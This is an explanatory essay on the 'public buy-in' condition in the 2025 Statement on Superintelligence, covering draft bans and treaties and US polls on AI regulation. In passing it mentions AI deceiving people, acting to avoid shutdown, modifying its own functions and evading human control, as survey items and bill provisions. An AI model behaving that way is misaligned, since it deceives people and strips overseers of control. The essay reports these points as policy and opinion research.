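# Public opinion on AI oversight, and what requiring a popular mandate to loosen it would produce

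## The proposal to keep AI restrictions until the public agrees to lift them

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence open letter. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system existed when the letter appeared, though several leading companies had named building one as their goal.

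The signatories were an unusually varied group. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 names, including the blogger's own. An earlier FLI open letter, in March 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The prohibition in the 2025 Statement has no end date, and somebody has to establish that its conditions hold before it can end.

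### What would count as buy-in

The signatories did not define buy-in, set a threshold for it or say who would measure it. They also did not say whether they meant the buy-in of Americans, of people in every country that builds advanced AI, or of the whole world. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed, restated the condition as "widespread public consent" in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Consent is arguably a weaker condition, because people can consent by not objecting, whereas buying in suggests that they want what they are agreeing to.

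The choice of measure alone could decide whether the restrictions are lifted. Suppose 45% of adults would allow superintelligence, 25% would refuse it and 30% have no view. If those with no view don't vote, a referendum that needs a simple majority passes with 64% of the votes cast. It would fail if the rule required a majority of all adults, and would narrowly fail if it required two thirds of the votes cast.

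Anthony Aguirre, FLI's co-founder, came closest to naming a measure of public agreement. He complained in the press release that developers had never asked humanity whether any of this was acceptable, and added, "We did." FLI had released a poll of Americans in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is safe, or none ever.

A poll is the cheapest way to measure buy-in, and most of the evidence about opinion on AI comes from polls. For a probability panel, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, and invites them to join. For an opt-in panel, people volunteer, usually online and often for small payments. The pollster then weights the answers from either kind of panel. If graduates make up 50% of the sample but 35% of the population, each graduate's answer counts 0.7 times and everyone else's 1.3 times. Weighting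 corrects for traits that the pollster has measured. It may not correct for others, such as comfort with technology, in which people who volunteer for online surveys could well differ from their neighbours. The margin of error covers only the error from random sampling. If a share p of a simple random sample of n people give a certain answer, the margin at the usual 95% level is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3 points either way for 1,000 people and a share near one half. Weighting generally widens it a little. Pollsters often print a similar figure for opt-in panels, but that figure assumes that weighting has removed the difference between volunteers and everybody else. Neither figure includes error from the wording of the question.

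### What a popular mandate could produce

The buy-in condition is one version of a popular-mandate requirement, a rule that a restriction may be loosened (weakened or removed) only after the public has approved, by a vote or some other agreed measure. The restrictions limit what AI developers may build, or what AI systems may do without human approval.

Such a requirement might act as a veto, where the law permits change but the public never approves any proposal that governments or companies put to it. It might instead delay change until the evidence on safety improves or people have grown used to weaker systems. Or it might lead to bargaining, because those who want the restriction lifted have to offer something in exchange, such as stricter liability, a share of the profits or a narrower permission than they first asked for.

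A delay is hard to tell from a veto while it is happening, because ten years of refusals would be consistent with both. Bargaining should be easier to recognise, since the proposals change from one vote to the next, but its preconditions are hard to meet. Somebody must have the authority to rewrite a rejected proposal and bring it back, and enough of the people who voted no must object to the terms rather than to superintelligence itself. A government can offer wage insurance to voters who fear for their jobs, but it has little to offer voters who expect the technology to kill them, other than good evidence that it won't.

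The outcome also depends heavily on the existing rule, which stays in force unless voters approve a change. Suppose that 40% of voters want strict limits on AI, 35% want loose ones, and 25% are unsure and vote against any change. A proposal to loosen strict limits would fail with 35% of the vote, and a proposal to tighten loose limits would fail with 40%. Two countries with identical opinions could therefore keep opposite laws until those opinions changed. Voting theorists have formal reasons to expect this bias towards the existing rule, though the example requires only a block of cautious voters.

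The United States has no prohibition on superintelligence, so Congress would first have to enact one by the ordinary procedure, without a referendum. Only then would the public's approval be needed to lift it. The natural defence of making the prohibition so much easier to enact than to lift is that a country that waits too long can still build the system later, while one that builds it too early may not get a second chance. This defence works if the country loses fairly little by waiting and the danger is large, and critics of the Statement tend to deny at least one of these.

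### The dispute over the Statement

Most of the debate in the days after publication left out the buy-in condition. According to thezvi, the AI policy analyst Dean Ball called the letter counterproductive and silly, and his objection was about enforcement. He argued that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible unless there was global coordination, which he expected to produce a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He thought that any policy spelled out in such detail "would not feel nice to sign".

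In a later exchange he narrowed the objection, saying he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. A ban "until proven safe" troubled him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. A permanent ban is the stricter policy, but he may have found it less troubling because it can remain a moral declaration, like a call to abolish slavery (a comparison Ball accepted). A requirement of proof obliges some authority to decide which experiments count towards the proof and which are already forbidden.

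Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, told Ball that he was surprised too. He had imagined that the drafters added the clause as a compromise, to make the letter more appealing to people like Ball. He granted that the Statement is not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remains. He also recalled colleagues at OpenAI saying that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks), because otherwise an angry public would not let them build it. If his memory is accurate, some people inside a leading laboratory already thought the public might stop them, and they planned to respond with persuasion. Requiring a popular mandate would give developers a much stronger reason to campaign, but it would not by itself give them a reason to offer better terms unless campaigning failed.

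Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended vagueness, arguing that a statement of values is useful even without a mechanism because it shows people how many others share their concern, and that specific plans can come later. He doubted that enforcement would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, argued that reformers were right to demand a ban on child labour before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence.

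Tegmark's comparison with the campaign against child labour supports the Statement as an open letter, but it is less helpful for the clause about lifting the ban. Legislators who restricted child labour had to set ages and hours, but not the conditions for allowing it again. A law on superintelligence that followed the Statement would also have to set conditions for lifting the ban, and neither Tegmark nor Alexander suggested how to start defining public buy-in.

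A harsher objection, from an anonymous reader commenting under thezvi's post, does concern public buy-in. The reader asked whether any technology had ever met the Statement's conditions, listing fire, the printing press, the chemical industry, cars, television and mobile phones. The reader argued that new technologies have always set off moral panics, so the rule would hold back AI "more or less forever", or at least until a secret military programme or a Chinese one made it pointless.

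Nobody banned those inventions pending public approval, so their history doesn't show how the public would have decided. Some people can panic about an invention while many more are eager to have it. Families bought television sets by the million, which is a form of public buy-in. The Statement also covers only one kind of system, and Russell said it was not a ban or "even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

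The objection holds only on timing. People came to accept cars largely by riding in them, and a prohibition on development rules out learning about superintelligence that way. Voters who must decide on it before it exists have to rely on experts, campaigns, and their experience of weaker systems. Their answer may therefore depend on the safety condition, since a real scientific consensus would give them a reason to approve that they now lack. Votes on nuclear power are better evidence here than the printing press, because some electorates did have to decide about a technology they feared.

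### What the drafted laws and treaties require

Three later texts put such restrictions into more or less legal form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, describes what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. Its authors are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers regard superintelligence built with anything like present methods as a threat to human survival. The proposed agreement would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

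The other two texts are American bills. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop construction of the large computing facilities that AI companies depend on. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) summarises the bill's terms, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained using 10²⁵ or more operations.

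| Text | What ends the restriction | Who decides | Direct role for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Not stated | Yes, but undefined |
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | Possibly: a years-long record of solving alignment problems, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project | An executive council, at first the United States and China | None among the conditions listed |
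| U.S. Senate, data-centre moratorium | Laws on product approval, workers' share of the gains and conditions for new sites, one of which must expressly end the moratorium | Congress | Affected communities could approve or reject each later site |
| Sanders and Casar, ban on superintelligence | Nothing; the ban is permanent | Congress, if it repealed the law | None |
| Sanders and Casar, pause on advanced AI | A new federal agency is running and has set rules and review processes | The agency | None |

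"Alignment" in the table means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open to debate and suggest that world leaders may wish to add others, such as conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. They quote the Statement's requirement of public buy-in in their introduction but do not include public approval among their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions. This fits their aim of giving as few parties as possible a say in modifying the agreement, so that it can be changed quickly in response to events. A required referendum in either country would work against that aim.

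They also acknowledge that a long halt may not hold. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen roughly threefold a year, they add, which would compound to a factor of about 240 over five years if the trend continued. This is why their agreement restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. These estimates also give some support to the anonymous reader's last point. If the public kept refusing, another country's government might settle the question without ever having asked its own citizens.

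When he announced the September bill on September 3, Sen. Bernie Sanders said, "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The sponsors' summary provides for no popular vote, however, so the people would determine it through Congress. The "permanent" ban could therefore be easier to undo than the Statement's conditional one, because a later Congress can repeal a statute by the ordinary procedure, without waiting for scientists to agree or for the public to approve.

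The ban's breadth matters more because it has no exit clause. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a far lower bar than outperforming all humans at nearly everything. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. The pause, by contrast, is meant to be temporary. Its length would depend on how fast an administration staffed the new department and wrote the rules, which it could rush if it opposed the law or drag out if it opposed the industry. None of this is close to happening. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely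 to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

Of the three texts, the March bill comes closest to requiring a popular mandate. Its findings quote the Statement, including the buy-in condition. Its moratorium on data centre construction would last until Congress passed a law expressly ending it. That law would have to give affected communities the power to approve or reject each new data centre or upgrade. The bill does not specify whether communities would decide by referendum or through their elected councils, or how far from the site a community extends.

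## What national surveys find about AI rules and the pace of development

About two thirds of American adults think AI is developing too fast, and a similar share think the government has done too little to regulate it. Pollsters with different methods and sponsors keep getting similar figures, so one badly written questionnaire can't explain the majorities.

Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast in a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In the same poll, 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according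 to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Fox News got similar answers from registered voters last winter, when six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly and one in three said the pace was about right (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*).

Answers on regulation are similar to those on the pace of development, though a person could think AI is moving too fast and still dislike any rule Congress might write. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summer survey from the University of Pennsylvania, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Two thirds told ABC News and the Washington Post in October that the federal government was not doing enough, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The share was 74% in Quinnipiac University's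 *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

Other pollsters ask people to choose between caution and speed. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll in which 80% also put protecting the public ahead of innovation. The majority was smaller in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, where 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

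In a September YouGov poll for CBS News, Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a February poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 54% thought companies were investing too much money in AI.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Recruitment | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
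| Pew Research Center | Feb 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults | Probability panel | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | Sept 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | Probability panel | Is AI technology in the U.S. developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
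| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | Sept 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 adults | Opt-in panel | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | Oct 9–13, 2026 | 2,545 adults | Probability panel | Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | Two thirds not enough, 22% about right |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults | Probability panel | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much, 1% not sure |
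| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults | Random telephone numbers | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not? | 74% no, 13% yes, 13% no opinion |
| Fox News, in Balara | May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Random draw from a voter file | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% public, 19% innovation |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Not stated | U.S. adults | Gallup Panel | Maintain safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it fast even with fewer rules? | 80% maintain, 9% fast, 11% unsure |
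| Economist/YouGov, in YouGov | Feb 13–16, 2026 | U.S. adults | Opt-in panel | Are companies investing too much, too little or the right amount in AI? | 54% too much, 22% right amount, 4% too little |
| Rutgers | July 5–Aug 1, 2026 | 5,154 adults | Opt-in panel | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

Pollsters find these majorities whether they select people at random or rely on volunteers. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, and Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. YouGov and Rutgers use volunteers. Volunteers can be careless, and the AI Policy Institute weighted the web sample for *AI Toplines* (2026), its June survey of likely voters, partly by whether people had passed attention checks.

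Sampling error is too small to overturn the majorities, but it makes small gaps between polls meaningless. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample raise the variance of its estimates. Its 1,320 respondents are therefore about as informative as a simple random sample of 790 (1,320 ÷ 1.67), which raises the margin of error from 2.7 points to 3.5. Annenberg's 68% is compatible with the two thirds in the ABC poll and nearly compatible with Quinnipiac's 74%, which has its own margin of 3.3 points. The questions also differ, as Quinnipiac did not offer "too much" as an answer.

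### The people who are not sure

Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share of people who think AI is moving too fast, but AP-NORC found 8 points more who think the pace is about right and 6 points more who think it is too slow. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's published answers add up to 99%, so its question probably didn't offer "not sure" as an answer.

If that explains the difference, most of the people who would have told Pew they were unsure chose "about right" or "too slow" when AP-NORC asked them, and hardly any chose "too fast". This would be odd, because one would expect people to choose "too slow" only if they had a definite opinion. The polls were also seven months apart, and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, which may also have affected the answers. An experiment that gave each version of the question to a random half of one sample would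 show whether the explanation is right.

A ballot has no "not sure" option either. If Pew's undecided respondents stayed home, people who think AI is developing too fast would make up 75% of the remaining voters (63 out of 84). If the undecided all voted with those content with the pace, the share would be 63%. Even the lower figure is a comfortable majority, although neither poll asked how people would vote on any law.

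Majorities of both parties also hold these views. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, and Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans say the government has done too little to regulate it. Even among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the write-up of its spring survey.

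The pattern by age is less clear. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 are more worried about the pace of AI development than people over 60. Yet in the Fox News poll, only 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, against 88% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may dislike what AI companies are doing without having much faith in regulation.

### Until it is safe, or never

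The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, also commissioned the survey that comes closest to measuring the buy-in the Statement asks for. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Its full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes all respondents as randomly selected and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the online panel's members volunteered to join it, so selecting from them at random does not produce a random sample of adults.

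The questions concerned expert-level AI, which would work autonomously and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which is essentially what the Statement calls superintelligence. Respondents read a description of each. The description of superhuman AI mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, and said that many researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to be rapid, possibly a matter of weeks. About half had not often thought about AI's long-term effects, so many were probably giving a first reaction to what they had just read.

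They then said how each kind of system should be developed:

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers that the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute's 64% for superhuman AI is the sum of the first two rows. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the two groups separately and disclosed that the institute gives money to its publisher. Hardin's press release combined the groups and described all 64% as people who want superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, although nearly half of them had said they would refuse it even then.

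The release also quoted Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", even people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and those who gave no clear answer.

Only the people who answered "after confirming" have said that they could later approve. If everyone voted in line with their answer on superhuman AI, 16% of adults would support a proposal to permit it today, with its safety unconfirmed, and 64% would oppose it. If the public came to believe that the systems were safe, the 34% who answered "after confirming" would change sides, and supporters would lead by 50% to 30%. Supporters would then win a simple majority by 50% to 46% even if the whole ambiguous group voted no. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need nearly all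 of that group to vote yes.

The real vote could go either way from there. Some of the 34% might reject any assurance from a government or company and vote like those who said never. Some of the 30% might soften after years of living with weaker systems, since saying "never" to a pollster doesn't commit them to anything. Approval would be easier to win for expert-level AI, where supporters would start with 57% and firm opponents with 17% if safety were confirmed.

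*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's own summary of the survey, reports that 64% support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, a figure unrelated to the survey's other 64%. It also reports that 73% support slow, heavily regulated development and 12% oppose it. Respondents rated each approach separately and could support several, so at least 37% supported both the pause and slow development (73 + 64 − 100). The two are compatible if the pause comes first, but some of these people may be endorsing anything that sounds careful. Regulation of the kind that applies to software was more popular than the pause.

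Respondents also recognized what they might lose by refusing superhuman AI, since 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, while 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Whatever they wanted, 67% thought superhuman AI would be built, and only 23% thought something would prevent it.

The institute also highlights a finding that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a list of things AI might do, asked which it could already do, and sorted people by how many they got right. Of the highest scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI never or only after confirmation, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. The test therefore partly measured whether people had heard alarming news about AI, and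 those who had would be expected to be more cautious.

People who claim expertise, however, tend to be less cautious. Among respondents who would let superhuman AI go ahead under present conditions, 36% rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert. Among all respondents working in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. Better information might therefore make voters more or less cautious, depending on who supplied it.

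### Slower, but ahead of China

In Bryson Gillette's survey, three in ten Americans said they would never allow superhuman AI, meaning a system that would outdo every human expert. This is compatible with CBS News's finding that very few want AI stopped, because CBS News asked about AI in general, which includes the chatbots that about half of adults now use. A law could satisfy both majorities by leaving existing products alone and restricting the most capable new ones.

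The wish to beat China is harder to satisfy at the same time. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do it faster than China. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) offered degrees of importance and found weaker agreement. In that survey, 43% said American leadership was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. Only 26% of adults under 30 called it extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those 65 and over.

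The United States can be cautious about AI and still stay ahead of China if China slows down too, or if the US lead is large enough to survive some delay. Americans don't generally believe their country has such a lead. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure.

Surveys find more support for caution about AI than for racing China. About 8 in 10 people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. The argument about China would be central to any campaign for looser rules, but it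 would start with the support of only about a fifth of voters. Many of those who prefer caution presumably already suspect that their country is behind.

Americans are more divided over whether to regulate AI together with other countries. In the Fox News poll in May, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries, including about 60% of Democrats, while 49% wanted it to act independently, including about 60% of Republicans. Gallup found more support for cooperation in developing AI, with 42% of respondents favouring work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies and 14% alone.

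All of these respondents live in the United States, and the Statement does not specify whose buy-in it requires. British, European or Chinese voters might weigh the risks differently, and a survey of Americans does not measure their views.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Most people who want more regulation doubt that their government can provide it. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of both the government (74% to 61%) and companies (65% to 53%). In the Fox News poll, according to Bevan, 63% lacked confidence in federal regulation. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

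Neither party has gained much from this. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. In the October poll for ABC and the Washington Post, the figures were 26%, 19% and 49%. In both polls, about three in ten adults approved of the handling of AI by President Trump, who opposes slowing it down.

In several surveys, people favour experts outside government and industry to oversee AI. Navigator Research found that people trusted them most to regulate it. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company testing its own. Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations,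 while the companies building the technology came fourth and a public vote ranked lower.

Many people still want the government to do much of the regulating. In the Gallup survey, 54% wanted it to make the rules for private AI companies, about as many as the 53% who wanted companies to agree on shared rules. In MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74% of voters backed a bipartisan agency, perhaps partly because it doesn't exist yet. But when Fox News asked voters in December to pick a single overseer, they split between the industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president.

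This distrust supports a popular-mandate requirement but also makes it harder to carry out. Voters who don't trust Congress or the companies have a good reason to want the final say before either loosens a rule. But they can't test a system themselves, so they need somebody to tell them whether it is safe, and a regulator that two thirds of them doubt would struggle to convince them. On this evidence, independent scientists would convince more of them, but not everyone, since one in five of Bryson Gillette's respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

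### Looser rules and more independence for AI

Most of these questions are about the speed of development or the amount of regulation. Under a popular-mandate requirement, voters would decide a narrower question, which is whether to lift a particular restriction after certain conditions had been met. People who think AI is developing too fast today could vote either way on that.

Gallup's question is the closest to a vote on loosening, because one of its two options is to reduce rules in exchange for faster progress. Only 9% chose it. But the option was unattractive as worded, with no mention of what faster progress would bring or which rules would go, and 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to some rules. A real proposal might offer particular medical treatments and keep most of the safeguards.

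The survey evidence on giving AI systems more independence concerns everyday decisions. Fewer than one in ten of Rutgers' respondents would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure, and between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would keep AI out altogether. Respondents were somewhat more accepting if a person made the decision, with 34% willing to let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole. Pew's June survey on health care, described in CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, found that more than half were open to AI analysing scans and laboratory results under a professional's supervision, while 41% did not want it making a diagnosis on its own.

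Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even so, 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on the human alone and 81% on both together. This may mean that proof of superior performance barely reduces the demand for human oversight. Or people may have expected a doctor and a machine to catch each other's mistakes, which would make choosing both sensible. Choosing both also had no downside in the survey, and the question would have been more revealing if keeping the human had meant a longer wait or a higher bill.

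Superintelligence would be harder to approve on these terms than a scan reader. A hospital can compare an AI tool with doctors on thousands of past scans whose correct diagnosis is known, but nobody has a similar record for a system more capable than its examiners. The "after confirming" answer in the Bryson Gillette survey did not specify what a confirmation would look like or who would issue it. It also offered respondents nothing in return for their consent. These items do not show whether a share of the profits, a treaty with China or a trial period that ends automatically would win over more of them.

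## How answers change with the wording and the alternatives offered

Most Americans prefer caution about AI however pollsters phrase the question, but their support for any particular policy depends heavily on the alternative offered. The clearest evidence is a survey of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran on June 10 and 11, 2026. The survey described three policies and presented them in pairs as forced choices, in which respondents picked one of the two or said they were not sure.

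Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal uses of AI, and the companies that make the models would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including ones to stop the models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. Under the "ban", nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until further research had proved them safe.

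| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation, 14% not sure |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% guardrails, 21% ban, 13% not sure |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 19% not sure |

In AI Policy Institute (2026), 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was guardrails. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure as the share who chose a ban. AIPI's description of its methods mentions split samples, in which different people see different versions of a question, but according to the crosstabs all 1,007 respondents answered both questions. At least 42% (63 − 21) therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. These answers are consistent, because someone who likes guardrails best and no regulation least would give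 both.

### Two ballots with opposite results

Suppose a ban like AIPI's is the existing rule and voters must approve any change to it. The table below describes an imaginary electorate of 100 people whose rankings reproduce AIPI's three results, excluding respondents who were not sure. Other mixtures of rankings would also fit.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Vote on lifting the ban, with no new rules | Vote on replacing the ban with guardrails |
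|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Ban, guardrails, no regulation | No | No |
| 55 | Guardrails, ban, no regulation | No | Yes |
| 12 | Guardrails, no regulation, ban | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | No regulation, guardrails, ban | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **21 yes, 79 no** | **76 yes, 24 no** |

Voters have the same preferences on both ballots. The 55 who rank guardrails first and the ban second decide both results, and they support lifting the ban only if rules replace it. An AI company that wanted the ban lifted would therefore have a strong reason to accept guardrails in exchange, and a popular-mandate requirement might produce this kind of bargain. The company could not then use a second vote to remove the guardrails, because that proposal would lose 91 to 9.

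The margin would be smaller if everyone who told AIPI they were not sure voted against change. Guardrails would then replace the ban with 66% of the vote, enough for a simple majority but just short of two thirds.

Even that may be optimistic, because AIPI described the guardrails partly by what they would achieve. Respondents who believe the rules will keep AI under human control have little reason to want a ban. In a real campaign, opponents would argue that nobody knows how to guarantee this, and some of the 55 would presumably believe them.

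AIPI asked parallel questions about data centres, and the results were closer. Given a choice between data centres in their community with no AI-specific rules and no new data centres at all, 57% chose to keep them out and 21% to allow them. When the data centres came with guardrails on the AI systems they ran, support for keeping them out fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them. Again, all 1,007 people answered both versions. A ballot proposal to lift an existing local ban would lose heavily without guardrails, but with them it would win 55% of those who had a view (47 out of 85). If the 15% who were not sure voted no, it would still fail.

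These guardrails could include worker retraining and help for people who lose their jobs, so respondents were judging a package that went well beyond safety. AIPI did not mention electricity bills, water or noise, which its guardrails would not address. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had read about regulated data centres before choosing between those and a ban. Some may have noticed that AIPI was changing one option at a time and answered accordingly. AIPI could have avoided this by splitting the sample.

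### Agreeing with a statement

AIPI found its largest majorities when it showed people a statement and asked whether they agreed. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

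Some people agree with almost anything a pollster puts to them, perhaps out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than objecting. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Agreeing was the cautious answer to all three statements here, so acquiescence can only have inflated the measured demand for caution.

Respondents' tendency to agree with any statement is unlikely to have created the majorities, though. Suppose a share a of respondents would agree with anything, and a share p of the rest sincerely agree. Total agreement is then a + (1 − a)p. If a were 15%, AIPI's 82% would imply that about 79% of the rest sincerely agreed. For that figure to be only 50%, a would have to be 64%, which is hard to believe.

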